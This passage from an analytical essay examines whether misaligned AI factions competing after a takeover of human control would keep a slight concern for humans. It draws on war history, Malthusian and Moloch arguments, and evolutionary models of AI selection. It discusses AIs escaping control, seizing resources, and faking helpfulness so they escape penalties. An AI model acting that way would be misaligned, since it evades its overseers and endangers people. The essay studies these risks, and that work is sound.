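If a faction's chance of winning equals its share of the combined strength, and it starts out even with its rival, it needs a concern for humans of about *s*/2 to divert a small fraction *s* of its strength to them. So a concern of one millionth is enough if protecting people takes less than two millionths of the faction's strength. If strength is proportional to the sunlight a faction collects, a faction that collects at least about one four-thousandth of the Sun's light can leave the Earth in full sunlight and stay within that limit. Shelters would use far less light,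 so the faction could provide them much sooner.

This is a good reply to the claim that rivalry always makes sparing humans too great a disadvantage. It does not remove the danger that people would die before the factions became so advanced. It also assumes that small differences in strength have only small effects on the result, but in some wars a slight lead might grow until it decided the winner. Even if the factions no longer wanted anything on Earth, they might still hit it while fighting each other. Premise 2 is most convincing for an early war between evenly matched factions on Earth. Much later, it might be true of only the weakest kinds of concern.

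### When human armies stop sparing civilians

Armies have often had some desire to spare civilians while trying to win a war, so their record is the closest thing to a test of premise 2. *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes 2006) analyzed wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found that two circumstances help explain why governments target civilians.

One circumstance is desperation in a war of attrition, where each side tries to wear the other down. Attacking civilians lets a government keep fighting while limiting its own losses, and may push the enemy to give up. Downes's example is Britain's starvation blockade of Germany in the First World War. The other circumstance is conquest. An army that intends to annex territory may try to get rid of the people living there because they could threaten its position now or rebel later.

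Desperation affects democracies too. *Restraint or Propellant?* (Downes 2007) reports that they kill more civilians in wars of attrition, and that in such wars they kill about as many as autocracies do, or perhaps more. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes discusses the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which civilians died but killing them was not the aim. He argues that the democracies beat much weaker opponents so quickly that they could win without giving up their norms, but he is uncertain whether they would show the same restraint against a stronger enemy. This is close to what premise 2 predicts, since the democracies had these norms in both kinds of war, and the norms protected civilians better when following them did not endanger victory.

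Guerrilla wars give governments another reason to kill civilians. Guerrillas are hard to defeat directly and often rely on local people for supplies, so a government may attack those people instead. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) studied 147 wars fought between 1945 and 2000 and found that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely when the guerrillas had strong popular support or posed a major military threat to the government.

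Balcells and Kalyvas (2014), in *Does Warfare Matter?*, found a similar contrast among civil wars. Conventional wars were deadlier on the battlefield, but irregular wars led to more victimization of civilians. So the risk to civilians depends heavily on whether hurting them also hurts the enemy, not just on how hard soldiers fight.

The record of wartime treaties is evidence about whether two factions could solve their dilemma by agreement. *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) examined all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that countries that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians, even when both sides had signed. States killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition or counterinsurgency, in long wars and in wars with expansive aims. Nobody could reliably enforce these treaties during a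 war, so the finding does not show that an agreement between AIs would fail. But it suggests that promises alone are a weak protection when breaking them seems likely to help a side win.

#### Strong armies that did not spare civilians

Colonial wars are evidence against the view that armies kill civilians mainly because they fear losing. *Civilized Barbarism* (MacDonald 2023) compiles 193 cases of states fighting colonial wars between 1816 and 2003. States deliberately used violence against civilians in 76% of these cases, compared with 31% of cases in wars against other states. Mass killing, which MacDonald defines as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years, occurred in 12% of the colonial cases and 6% of the interstate cases.

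MacDonald then estimated how much various conditions changed the probability that a colonial power would target civilians:

| Condition | Increase in probability |
|---|---|
| The opponent used guerrilla tactics | 18 percentage points |
| The colonial power ruled through local intermediaries, compared with direct rule | 34 percentage points |
| The colonial power saw the opponent as racially different | 46 percentage points |
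| The colony had many settlers, compared with direct rule | 61 percentage points |

The effect of guerrilla tactics fits the idea that military incentives matter. MacDonald gives the example of the British East India Company, which fought the Sikhs in conventional battles in 1846 and did not systematically burn villages or crops. In 1855 it faced a guerrilla campaign by the Santal people of Bengal and destroyed their villages.

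But the other three effects are larger. Settlers wanted land and labor, and colonial governments gave local allies considerable freedom to loot and kill. Officials also claimed that the ordinary limits on war did not apply to people they considered uncivilized. In the Boer War of 1899–1902, British forces treated Boer civilians terribly, and thousands died in concentration camps, but officials responded to criticism by trying to improve the camps. In the Zulu Rebellion of 1906, by contrast, colonial forces drove starving women and children back into the bush.

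Colonial armies usually had far better weapons than their opponents, although the colonial governments behind them were often weak. Their record therefore gives some support to premise 2, but also reason for caution about what follows from it. Pressure can make fighters abandon restraint, but relieving the pressure does little for victims they hardly value.

In an earlier count of 84 cases, Downes found that only 29% of colonial powers had targeted civilians. MacDonald attributes the difference partly to his larger sample and partly to newer research that uncovered abuses in wars once regarded as restrained.

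#### Desperation or lack of discipline

Wars differ in many ways, so comparing them makes it hard to isolate the effect of the pressure of fighting. Two studies partly avoid this problem by following a single campaign, the war in Italy from 1943 to 1945, as the front line moved.

Costalli, Moro and Ruggeri (2020) argue in *The Logic of Vulnerability and Civilian Victimization* that a moving front makes occupying forces vulnerable. Supplies become unreliable, and the occupiers know less about who and where the insurgents are. They respond with more violence against civilians, partly to stop information from leaking and partly to protect their supplies. The researchers compared matched areas before and after the front moved, and the pattern of Nazi and Fascist violence supported this account.

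Bertazzini and Giorcelli, in *The Economics of Civilian Victimization*, found that the probability of indiscriminate violence rose 13-fold when the front line became active in an area. They attribute the rise to soldiers being less likely to answer for what they did. If they are right, we may learn little about AI factions from much of the killing, because an AI that runs on thousands of copies of itself might have no undisciplined soldiers. If Costalli and colleagues are right, the comparison is closer, because any faction can be short of supplies and information.

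#### When fighters do not need civilians

Yuri Zhukov (2026), in *One-Sided Violence in Two-Sided Wars*, asks why one side in a war often keeps up its violence while the other holds back. In his model, both sides want cooperation from the same civilians. If one side punishes mostly people who help its enemy, civilians can protect themselves by switching to its side. If it attacks people indiscriminately, switching offers no protection, and they have more reason to help the enemy. A side can withstand this reaction only if it doesn't need the civilians' cooperation, for example because it has oil money or foreign troops.

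Zhukov tested the model on monthly records from districts in 50 countries, which gave him 136 estimates for different periods of conflict. In 62% of them, neither side was clearly more persistent in its one-sided violence. In 74%, more precise targeting by the government's side was associated with more persistent one-sided violence by that side. This association was statistically significant in 39% of the estimates, and never significant in the opposite direction.

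In 16 of the 136 estimates, the government's side kept up one-sided violence even where its targeting was mostly indiscriminate. Zhukov takes this as a sign that the government had resources from elsewhere. In the Central African Republic, for example, the balance shifted toward the government in the period when Russia's Wagner Group arrived with fighters and supplies. The evidence for this part of the model is weaker because a government that receives foreign troops usually changes in other ways too.

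An AI faction with robot workers and its own power plants would need civilians even less than Wagner did. In her book on civil wars, Jessica Stanton argues that fighters also often limit their violence because they want support at home or abroad, but after an AI takeover there may be no foreign government or voting public whose support is worth having.

The same independence would remove many of the reasons to attack people. Guerrillas eat food that villagers grow, and armies use shells that civilians make, but a rival AI might need nothing from humans, in which case killing them would not harm it. These studies mostly measure deliberate attacks on civilians, whereas the AIs in Christiano's argument kill people largely as a side effect of building and fighting quickly. A closer historical comparison would be how many unintended civilian deaths an army will accept as its chance of winning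 falls, which these studies were not designed to measure.

The figures also can't be used as estimates of *d*. A general may spare a town out of conscience, under orders, for fear of revenge, or because destroying it would not help him. We can't tell from his decision how much of the war he would have risked for its people. If he would have risked even one percent, his concern was thousands of times stronger than the one-millionth assumed in the calculation above.

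## The Malthusian and “Moloch” arguments that competition consumes every luxury

Several writers have argued that long competition uses up every surplus and eliminates whatever the surplus supported. Concern for humans is a luxury in this sense, since it takes resources and does little to help an AI win. If these writers are right, a faction that can easily spare humans today may be unable to do so later, because its rivals keep growing.

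### How growth uses up a surplus

The English economist Thomas Malthus gave the classic version of this argument in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He argued that a population can keep doubling while its food supply grows only by steady additions, so the population eventually catches up with the food.

Suppose a valley can feed 1,000 people and 125 settlers arrive. The valley can produce eight times as much food as they need, so they can hold feasts, support musicians and build a temple. If their population doubles every generation, the valley has 1,000 people after three generations, and each has just enough to live on. Better farming that doubles the harvest delays this by only one generation.

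At first, a family that gives 5% of its food to the temple still has more than seven times what it needs. Once the valley is full, the same gift leaves the family 5% short, and some of its children starve. Families that give nothing take over its land, and eventually no one gives to the temple.

The temple disappears only because some families stop giving. If every family gave 5% forever, the valley would support 950 people and the temple would survive. Scarcity removes a luxury when some competitors do without it and can replace those who keep it.

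Over the past two centuries, average incomes have risen instead. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, explains that economies grew faster than populations, partly because people reproduce slowly and often want few children. He calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our preferences do not maximize how many descendants we have under present conditions. Most people, for example, do not want to donate to a sperm or egg bank. Some groups do grow quickly, such as the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control and whose women have nine children on average.

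### Minds that can be copied

In his 1994 article *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to uploads. Suppose running an upload costs $1 an hour in hardware and electricity, and its work earns $50. Anyone who runs another copy makes a profit of $49 an hour, so people keep making copies until competition for work pushes the wage down to about $1. A copy that spends a tenth of its time on music then earns too little to pay for its hardware and electricity.

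Bostrom notes that copies need no childhood, so their population could double in days or less. A program that guaranteed each of them an income would soon go bankrupt. Settling space would not solve the problem, because even colonists moving at the speed of light would gain territory too slowly. Between years 1,000 and 2,000 of their travel, the volume they could reach would grow eightfold, while a population that doubled every year would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰¹.

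Hanson later called the present the "dream time." Wealth has grown faster than population for a while, so people can keep beliefs and habits that don't help them survive. He expects most of our descendants to live near subsistence again.

AIs are already software that anyone with the files and the hardware can copy, so his argument applies to them without brain scanning. They might also have a dream time of their own. An industry that started with the 20 terawatts people use now and doubled its power use every year would need about 44 years to use all the Sun's light. Until then, factions could keep growing without taking anything from one another, though they might still fight over who grew fastest.

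But a faction resembles an owner more than a worker. When copies multiply and wages fall, the income from scarce hardware goes to its owner. A faction's copies might have nothing to spare while the faction as a whole had a vast surplus. It could spend some of that surplus on humans unless it had to invest everything in growth or weapons to stop a rival from taking it. The Malthusian argument therefore applies to spending on humans only when rivals can punish a faction for spending on anything but growth or weapons.

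### The race to the stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes space colonization as a competition of this kind. Probes settle around a star, build a colony there and launch new probes toward more distant stars. Nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars. Hanson concludes that the colonists near the leading edge will eventually be those who can sustain the highest average speed. If colonists stop for a century to build something beautiful, others reach the next stars first.

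Selection for faster colonists requires many rounds of settlement. *Space races*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that each hop in Hanson's model is short, so faster colonists have many generations in which they can displace slower ones. If probes fly directly to distant galaxies, there are few generations and much less opportunity for displacement. In Hanson (2008), the outcome also depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

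Such a race would probably be most dangerous for people on Earth at the beginning, when pausing to build shelters would delay a faction's first probes. Once the leading colonists are many light-years away, killing everyone on Earth would no longer help them go faster. Factions still in our solar system might want the Earth for other reasons, but the race at the frontier would not force them to take it.

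### Bostrom's two futures

Bostrom describes two ways in which competition could remove what people value while producing ever more complex beings. In the first, uploaded minds save effort by outsourcing arithmetic, language and even personal decisions to specialized software. Uploads that still do these things themselves become inefficient hobbyists, and the result may be a rich, intelligent society with nobody conscious in it. In the second, the workers are still conscious but do nothing except drudgery, because humor, love and games no longer help them compete. Bostrom does not predict either outcome, but he argues that past progress gives us little reason to expect evolution to keep producing things we value.

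Bostrom also distinguishes two ways to be outcompeted. One group may lose its resources and die out, or it may keep them while the other group grows much faster. The second outcome would be a terrible waste in his view, because the faster group would use most of the universe for nothing worthwhile. But it could be quite good for humans who only need one planet. If a faction that protects people falls from half of all resources to a thousandth, while the total grows a millionfold, it ends up 2,000 times richer. It can still protect them as long as its rivals leave it alone, but Bostrom doubts the slower group could stop the faster one from robbing it.

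If the two groups did fight, the less efficient one might not lose. Bostrom points out that these agents, unlike plants, can form alliances, and that advanced minds might be able to make permanent commitments that others could verify. Before a war was decided, a coalition might offer good terms to anyone willing to join. A faction with a weak concern for humans could make human survival one of its conditions for joining.

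Bostrom argues that only a singleton could control evolution reliably. One country could tax drudgery and subsidize leisure, but countries that cared only about growth would overtake it. A singleton would have no outside competitors to overtake it, though it would still have to control what developed inside it. Bostrom admits that a singleton might also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

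He gives another reason to doubt that separate agents would protect what they value. The survival of happy, playful beings may be a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they contribute, so each person may leave it to others. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, by the research organization Forethought, examines the same problem and reports that, for most of the kinds of preferences it checked, coordination increased spending on goods that everyone values.

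Factions that all cared slightly about humans could also have this problem, but it would probably be small in peacetime, because sparing humans takes so few resources that one faction might willingly supply them alone.

### Alexander's trap and what holds it back

Scott Alexander collected many such cases in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, and Alexander took the image from an Allen Ginsberg poem. He uses Moloch to represent systems that nobody designed and everybody hates, but that continue because of the incentives they create.

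One of his examples has 1,000 fish farms on a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm reduces every farm's income by $1 a month. Without filters, they all earn nothing. Filters cost $300 a month, so if everyone uses one, everyone earns $700. But an owner who switches his filter off earns $999, while the others earn $699. They notice and switch theirs off too, until nobody earns anything.

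This is a multipolar trap like the one the two warring factions faced, but with many more parties. In Alexander's account, it begins when someone gets ahead by sacrificing something, and the others must do the same or lose. Afterwards everyone is about as competitive as before, but "the sacrificed value is gone forever," as *Notes From Moloch* quotes from his essay.

Alexander gives four reasons why this has not already destroyed everything people value, and he thinks technology weakens the first three.

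Hanson calls a period of excess resources the "dream time." When there is plenty for everyone, people can make art and care for the sick without a ruthless competitor replacing them. New technology creates surpluses, but it also helps competitors grow until they have used them up. AI factions could have an enormous surplus at first and use it up very quickly.

Physical limits sometimes make cruelty inefficient. In Alexander's example, slaves often work better when their owners treat them relatively well. Technology can remove such limits by making the exploited workers unnecessary. An AI faction that still needs human technicians has a practical reason to feed them, but it loses that reason once robots can do their jobs.

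Competition can serve people, because companies usually have to please customers and politicians have to please voters. This can fail, as when coffee growers find a pesticide that increases their harvest but makes unsuspecting customers sick. After an AI takeover, it might fail completely, because humans would have little that an AI wanted to buy and no votes that counted. But AI factions could still trade with one another, so a faction that cared about humans might pay its rivals to leave humans alone.

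**Coordination** can restrain competition when people agree to stop or a government makes them. Alexander considers this the only restraint that might last. Technology could strengthen coordination if AIs can inspect one another's code, or weaken it by giving each side more power to do harm before anyone can respond.

Alexander thinks stronger outsiders would eventually overrun a small protected community. He hopes instead for what he calls a Gardener, a superintelligence powerful enough to end the competition and devoted to human values. A unified order of misaligned AIs would also have that power, but it would not be devoted to human values.

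### Competition is rarely perfect

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that most of the world does not work this way. He goes through Alexander's examples and finds that most of the predicted disasters have not happened. Kingdoms do not reliably expand until they collapse, and most countries spend a reasonable share of their income on armies. He thinks people who expect such disasters are treating life as if it were perfect competition.

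Economists define perfect competition as a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and full information. The price of a product then falls to the cost of making one more unit, and a company that spends anything extra on kindness loses money. Real companies often have products that others cannot copy or customers who are slow to leave, so they can waste some money and survive.

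Two AI factions after a takeover would also be far from perfect competition, because there would be only two and a third might find it very hard to enter. But a contest between two rivals can still be harsh. An army slightly weaker than its only enemy may lose everything, whereas a company with slightly higher costs than its only rival may just make a smaller profit. Mowshowitz limits his reassurance to shorter-term problems and says it "won't cut it against an AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

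José Luis Ricón, another blogger, replied to Alexander in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*. He thinks the traps look inescapable mainly because Alexander assumes that people are completely selfish, and that making them 95% selfish would solve much of the problem. That would not be enough in the fish farm example. Suppose an owner values a neighbor's dollar at five cents. Switching off his filter saves him $300 and reduces his own income by $1. It also takes $999 from his neighbors, but he counts that loss as only about $50, so he switches it off. He would have to value a neighbor's dollar at about 30 cents to leave the filter on, and an AI's residual concern for humans could be thousands of times weaker than that.

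Ricón's other arguments don't depend on the parties being very kind. People who deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating, and rivals can make contracts or merge. His example is the payment companies PayPal and X.com, which competed so hard that many PayPal employees worked 100-hour weeks. In 2000 both feared that a financial crash would ruin them, so they merged on equal terms. Two AI factions that foresaw a ruinous war could also merge into a unified order.

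He adds that people, unlike evolution, can foresee a disaster and prepare for it. This is a good reason not to treat AIs like Malthus's settlers. But Bostrom points out that foresight can also speed up the loss. A power that expects to fall behind if it keeps its luxuries may give them up before any rival overtakes it. A faction could abandon humans for the same reason, even if the rival it feared never attacked.

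### Two problems with different remedies

In a July 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith criticized Alexander's essay for not separating two problems clearly enough. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off than they could be. For example, two countries may both build huge arsenals even though both would rather have small ones. An agreement can solve this problem, because everyone wants it to end. Carlsmith admits that reaching and enforcing one may be hard, but he is fairly optimistic that better technology will help.

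The second problem is that some goals put an agent at a competitive disadvantage, and rivals without those goals have no wish to change that. Carlsmith's main example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to consume resources and spread as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a galaxy lets an agent reach the next one 1% faster. An AI that wants to turn galaxies into paper clips would prefer that it and its rivals all agree not to burn them. The locust wants to burn them, so it has no reason to agree. This is an exception to the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that agents with different goals can all use the same best strategy for gaining power.

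Carlsmith lists other possible disadvantages, including refusing to lie or having to protect fragile biological humans. To deal with this second problem, someone may have to stop the stronger kinds of agents from arising or growing too powerful. He finds this frightening and compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children so they could not overthrow him.

How much the second problem matters depends on who the rivals are and how they fight. Carlsmith concedes that he is free to imagine the most dangerous rival, and that real rivals may have handicaps of their own. A commenter on the talk thinks it about 80% likely that whoever reaches resources in space first can defend them with little effort. Locusts could then take unclaimed stars faster than anyone else, but could not easily take Earth from a faction that already protected it.

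The loss of concern for humans can be either problem. It is the first if every powerful faction cares about humans but each abandons them to avoid falling behind, because the factions then cannot act on their concern.

The second problem would be more common, because some factions would probably not care about humans at all. Such a faction would not have to protect people and would not regret their deaths. If it wins, or if its descendants outgrow everyone else's, those in power will no longer care about humans.

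However, a faction that does not care about humans need not be a locust, so it might still agree to an equal pause if offered something in return. An agreement can therefore help in many cases of the second kind, though Carlsmith's division might suggest otherwise. It works only while the factions that care about humans are strong enough to enforce it or have something to offer. They would also have to keep new factions from breaking it for as long as humans were to survive, and a coalition able to do that would already be close to a unified order.

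## How selection among AIs could remove concern for humans, and how fast

Selection could make premise 3 true if AIs that care about humans leave fewer successors than AIs that don't. This would require AI factions to evolve roughly as animals do, and quickly enough to matter.

### Whether AI factions can evolve

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin proposed that natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some kinds of individuals leave more offspring than others. These conditions don't require genes, so people have applied them to languages, companies and web browsers as well as animals.

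Selection can remove concern for humans only if some factions care more than others. If every faction runs copies of the same model, probably all of them care or none do. Factions that started in different companies would differ in many ways, but perhaps not in how much they care about humans.

Selection also requires successors to resemble the AIs that built them. An AI can copy itself exactly, but a faction at war would want a better successor. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026) points out that an advanced AI might design a successor that has little in common with it. If the successors of AIs that care about humans were no more likely to care than the successors of other AIs, it would not matter for humans which AIs had the most successors.

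The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich add in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI developers borrow heavily from one another, which mixes the lines of descent and weakens selection. Borrowing could help factions that care about humans, because a faction can catch up by copying a rival's better robots without adopting the rival's goals.

AIs can also pass on what they learn during their lives. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models how this kind of inheritance changes the speed of evolution. A faction that lost ground by defending a city might build that lesson into every later AI, making them all less willing to defend cities, even if they had never tried it.

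Finally, caring about humans has to be part of why some factions do worse. Suppose a faction wins because its data centers happen to be out of range of the enemy's missiles. Its values spread with its power, but only by luck, and the next war could just as easily go to a faction with the opposite values.

Researchers can create all three conditions on purpose. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), language-model agents answered arithmetic problems for money. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt they made by altering the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. For comparison, they also ran a version in which they chose the agent to copy from at random. The agents evolved undesirable traits that nobody had directly rewarded. So selection can act on AI agents, at least when experimenters decide when an agent dies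 and what replaces it. Two AI empires at war might have no such regular deaths and replacements.

### Hendrycks's argument and the comparison with dogs

The best-known argument that AIs will evolve to disregard humans is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that AIs will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection and that the most influential ones will therefore become selfish. By this he means that they will behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He usually counts an AI as selfish if it is not generous to humans, even if it is generous to other AIs.

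One of Hendrycks's examples is the lion. Males often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would not last, since the lions that carried it would have fewer cubs of their own. Hendrycks thinks something similar will happen to AIs. If one AI is easy to switch off and a company has come to depend on another, the second will probably last longer, even if nobody planned it.

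Hendrycks argues that the selection pressure comes from competition between companies and between armies. It will be stronger if AIs change quickly, if there are many different ones, and if the competition is fierce. Developers' good intentions would not be enough to stop it, because someone else could build a more selfish AI that did better. He therefore treats nearly all commercial AI development as natural selection, even though people make the decisions.

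Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. Breeders kill dogs that attack people, or keep them from having puppies, so most dogs have become meek. Which traits evolve depends on what determines who reproduces. So far people have decided which AIs to develop and release, and they mostly want AIs that are helpful and obedient. Competition can even make a product safer, as it did with airliners, because passengers want safe flights.

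*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees, arguing that selection for usefulness makes AIs submissive and that the real danger is an AI that flatters people with unhealthy beliefs. Boudry and Friederich are more cautious. They note that domestication doesn't guarantee harmless AIs, since an army could breed them for killing, just as some people breed dogs for fighting.

Domesticating AIs, like breeding animals, also requires telling good ones from bad ones. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model people who limit the spread of AIs that seem to serve only themselves, but who misjudge one AI in ten. In their example, really helping people lowers an AI's growth by 10%, and faking it well enough to avoid any penalty lowers it by 15%. If the penalty is 30% of growth, the helpful AIs spread fastest. If it is 90%, the fakers do, because the larger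 penalty also falls on helpful AIs that people misjudge. Domestication might therefore leave AIs with less concern for humans than their behavior suggests.

After a takeover, humans would no longer choose which AIs get copied, as breeders choose among animals. Boudry and Friederich accept that this changes the argument. If AIs copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing power, they would be like domestic animals that had gone feral, and natural selection could then make them dangerous in the way Hendrycks describes. In *The Selfish Machine*, a plain-language summary, Boudry (2025) says that Hendrycks's paper led him to take such scenarios more seriously. Rival AI factions that had escaped human control would be close to this situation.

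Boudry and Friederich also give a reply that does not depend on people: superintelligent AIs could plan their own development, so they would have no reason to submit to a blind process. This is a good reason to expect that an AI's successors will not be random variations on it. But an AI can plan its own successors without controlling its rivals' successors. Companies plan their products carefully, and some still go bankrupt. If the factions that care about humans are losing, separate planning by each faction will not preserve that concern unless the caring factions plan well enough to stop losing.

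### How fast slight caring would disappear

Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, applied the evolutionary argument to AIs that care only slightly about humans. He expects an explosion of AIs building other AIs. Some will care about humans a little more than others, and some will be better at seizing resources and at building successors that do the same. After many generations, the AIs' values will be the ones that spread best early on. Nothing in this process favors caring about humans for their own sake, so Tyre thinks tiny amounts of caring are especially likely to disappear. He allows that AIs might learn to coordinate before that happens.

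Some arithmetic shows how long this would take. Suppose half of all AIs care about humans, and that caring reduces an AI's number of successors by a fraction *c* in each generation. The ratio of AIs that care to AIs that don't starts at 1 and shrinks by the factor 1 − *c* each time. After *n* generations it is (1 − *c*)ⁿ. The AIs that care are down to 1% of the population when this ratio reaches 1/99, which happens when

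*n* = ln 99 / −ln(1 − *c*),

or about 4.6/*c* when *c* is small.

| Successors lost by caring (*c*) | Generations to fall from half to 1% | Time if a generation lasts three months | Time if a generation lasts an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 11 years | 2 days |
| 1% | About 460 | About 115 years | 19 days |
| One millionth | 4.6 million | 1.1 million years | About 520 years |
| One billionth | 4.6 billion | 1.1 billion years | About 520,000 years |

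Lo and Zhao define a generation as one cycle of training and release, which now lasts between three months and a year. Hendrycks suggests that AIs might eventually go through thousands of changes an hour. The table shows that a large disadvantage would remove concern quickly at almost any speed, while a disadvantage of a billionth would take longer to do so than our species has existed, even with a new generation every hour.

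The decline also takes longer if AIs that don't care about humans are rare at first. If there is one of them for every million that care, and caring reduces an AI's successors by 1%, the two kinds become equally common after about 1,400 generations.

Lo and Zhao's model contains the same arithmetic as a special case. If people treat all AIs alike, and helping people takes 5% of an AI's resources, then after 50 generations the ratio of helpful AIs to others falls to about 8% of its starting value. People can prevent this by repairing helpful AIs first after a breakdown that affects many AIs at once. But this works only while AIs need people to repair them, which they presumably would not after a takeover.

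Selection in the model is slow when the differences among AIs are small. In three simulations of what happens after human control ends, the population typically took between 600 and 2,200 generations to get close to its final mix. Concern for humans might therefore look safe long after it had begun to disappear.

#### Counting growth instead of generations

The figures in the last column of the table are probably too pessimistic for short generations. An AI that spends part of its income on humans gives up some growth, but very little growth happens in an hour, so *c* would be smaller too. It makes more sense to count how many times a faction doubles in size.

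An industry's power use would have to double about 110 times to grow from what people use now to the output of a billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each. Suppose two factions start out equal and both grow that much. If one of them diverts a millionth of its investment to humans throughout, it ends up less than 0.01% smaller than its rival. It would have to divert about 6% to fall from half of all resources to 1%.

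This calculation applies only while there are unclaimed resources. Once they are all claimed, factions can grow only by taking resources from one another, and selection could continue as long as they did. The calculation also leaves out any delay that lets a rival reach resources first. But it suggests that ordinary growth, even on an enormous scale, would do very little to remove a concern that takes few resources.

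#### Weak concern is hard to select against

These figures count against the claim that tiny amounts of caring are especially vulnerable. They support Christiano's point that selection puts almost no pressure against a kindness too small to affect performance.

A weak concern for humans also does a faction little harm, because the faction would let people die before it accepted a serious disadvantage. The concern can therefore survive selection even if it doesn't keep people alive.

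An AI that followed a rule against killing, no matter how many resources that took, could lose badly to a rival that was willing to kill. Selection would therefore tend to remove the kinds of concern that protect people most reliably, while leaving many AIs with a mild concern for people that they rarely acted on.

One reader of Tyre's argument suggested that a lack of coordination could help humans. Among many separate AIs, a few might keep small leftover values that selection had not removed and nobody had bothered to delete.

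### When a tiny lead wins everything

Tyre's argument works better if small disadvantages have large effects. A runner who finishes a hundredth of a second behind the winner is almost as fast, but does not get the gold medal. War between AIs might be similar, in which case *c* could be far larger than the share of resources a faction spends on humans.

Economists sometimes describe contests with a formula in which a side of strength *a* beats a side of strength *b* with probability

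*a*ᵏ / (*a*ᵏ + *b*ᵏ).

The number *k* measures how much small differences in strength matter. When *k* is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength, as in the earlier calculations about war. When *k* is very large, the stronger side almost always wins.

In the earlier example, a faction that paused for a month to build shelters ended up about 6% weaker than its rival. Another faction, by contrast, might give up only a millionth of its strength to protect people.

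| How much small differences matter (*k*) | Chance of winning after pausing for a month | Chance of winning after giving up a millionth of its strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.6% | Almost exactly 50% |
| 10 | 35.9% | Almost exactly 50% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 49.998% |
| 1 million | Practically zero | 27% |

A month's pause can easily lead to near-certain defeat. But a millionth of a faction's strength makes a real difference only if the outcome is almost completely predictable. Most wars are less predictable than that, because weapons fail and commanders misjudge the enemy. Such accidents would usually matter more than a millionth of either side's factories.

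A race to claim something could be more predictable. If two probes are heading for the same asteroid and the first to land can keep the other off, arriving a minute early may be enough to win it. Winner-take-all contests are therefore a strong reason to worry that AIs will lose any concern for humans that slows a faction down at the start, but a much weaker reason to expect them to lose a concern that takes a few resources and no time.

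### Losing a concern that nothing maintains

An AI population can lose a trait even when the trait is not a disadvantage. Most mammals can make their own vitamin C, but humans cannot. Our distant ancestors probably got plenty of it from their food, so a mutation that broke a gene needed to make it did them no harm, and the working version eventually disappeared.

Harris uses a result from biology called the Price equation, which separates this kind of loss from selection. Let *z* measure how much an AI cares about humans, and let *f* be its number of successors. Then from one generation to the next,

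change in average *z* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + average of (*z*′ − *z*),

where *f̄* is the average number of successors and *z*′ is how much an AI's successors care on average. The second average gives more weight to AIs with more successors. The first term is selection. It is negative if AIs that care more tend to have fewer successors. The second term is the change that happens between an AI and the AIs it builds. It can be negative even if every AI has the same number of successors.

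Suppose all AIs care about humans at first, caring has no effect on how many successors they build, and each redesign has a 1% chance of removing the concern by accident. Half of the AIs have lost it after 69 redesigns, and 99% have lost it after about 460. A concern for humans that takes only a billionth of an AI's resources disappears just as fast as any other.

This seems to be a better argument for Tyre's conclusion than selection is. A designer would soon notice if an AI's successor could no longer aim a missile, but might not notice if it had lost a small concern for humans, because that concern has little effect on the AI's work.

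It is hard to say how often AIs would lose concern for humans this way. The loss could happen when AIs redesign their successors, especially if they train them from scratch without fully understanding what the training does. Exact copying would not cause it, because a computer can check that two files are identical. An AI that wanted to protect its goals would have a reason to look for such losses and correct them.

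Redesign could sometimes restore concern. If successors learned from human writing, as today's models do, some might care about humans even if the AIs that built them did not. If redesign removes concern 1% of the time and restores it 0.1% of the time, about 9% of AIs care about humans in the long run, compared with none if redesign never restores concern.

Exact copying would help a caring AI protect its concern for humans from accidental changes, but a ruthless AI could also use it to preserve the traits that made it win. Harris shows that natural selection does not have to make self-designing AIs better at reproducing, and that they could even get worse if each generation happens to build less successful descendants. But if there is a limit to how successful an AI can be, and every AI has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself, the population comes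 to consist of the most successful kinds it can reach.

### Few factions or many

The generation arithmetic assumes a large population, in which good and bad luck even out. With only a few factions, luck can matter more than a small disadvantage.

In a standard model from population genetics, the number of factions stays the same, and each new faction descends from one chosen at random from the previous generation. Suppose five of ten factions care about humans, and caring has no effect on a faction's success. After about a dozen generations, usually either all ten care or none do, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Biologists call this kind of random change genetic drift.

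If half the factions care about humans at first and caring reduces a faction's successors by 1%, concern spreads to all of them about 47.5% of the time when there are ten factions. When there are a thousand, this happens only about once in 22,000 times. The disadvantage is the same in both cases, but chance has less influence on the outcome in the larger population. Concern could therefore be much less likely to survive among many small AI factions than among a few large ones, even if the fighting between them was no fiercer.

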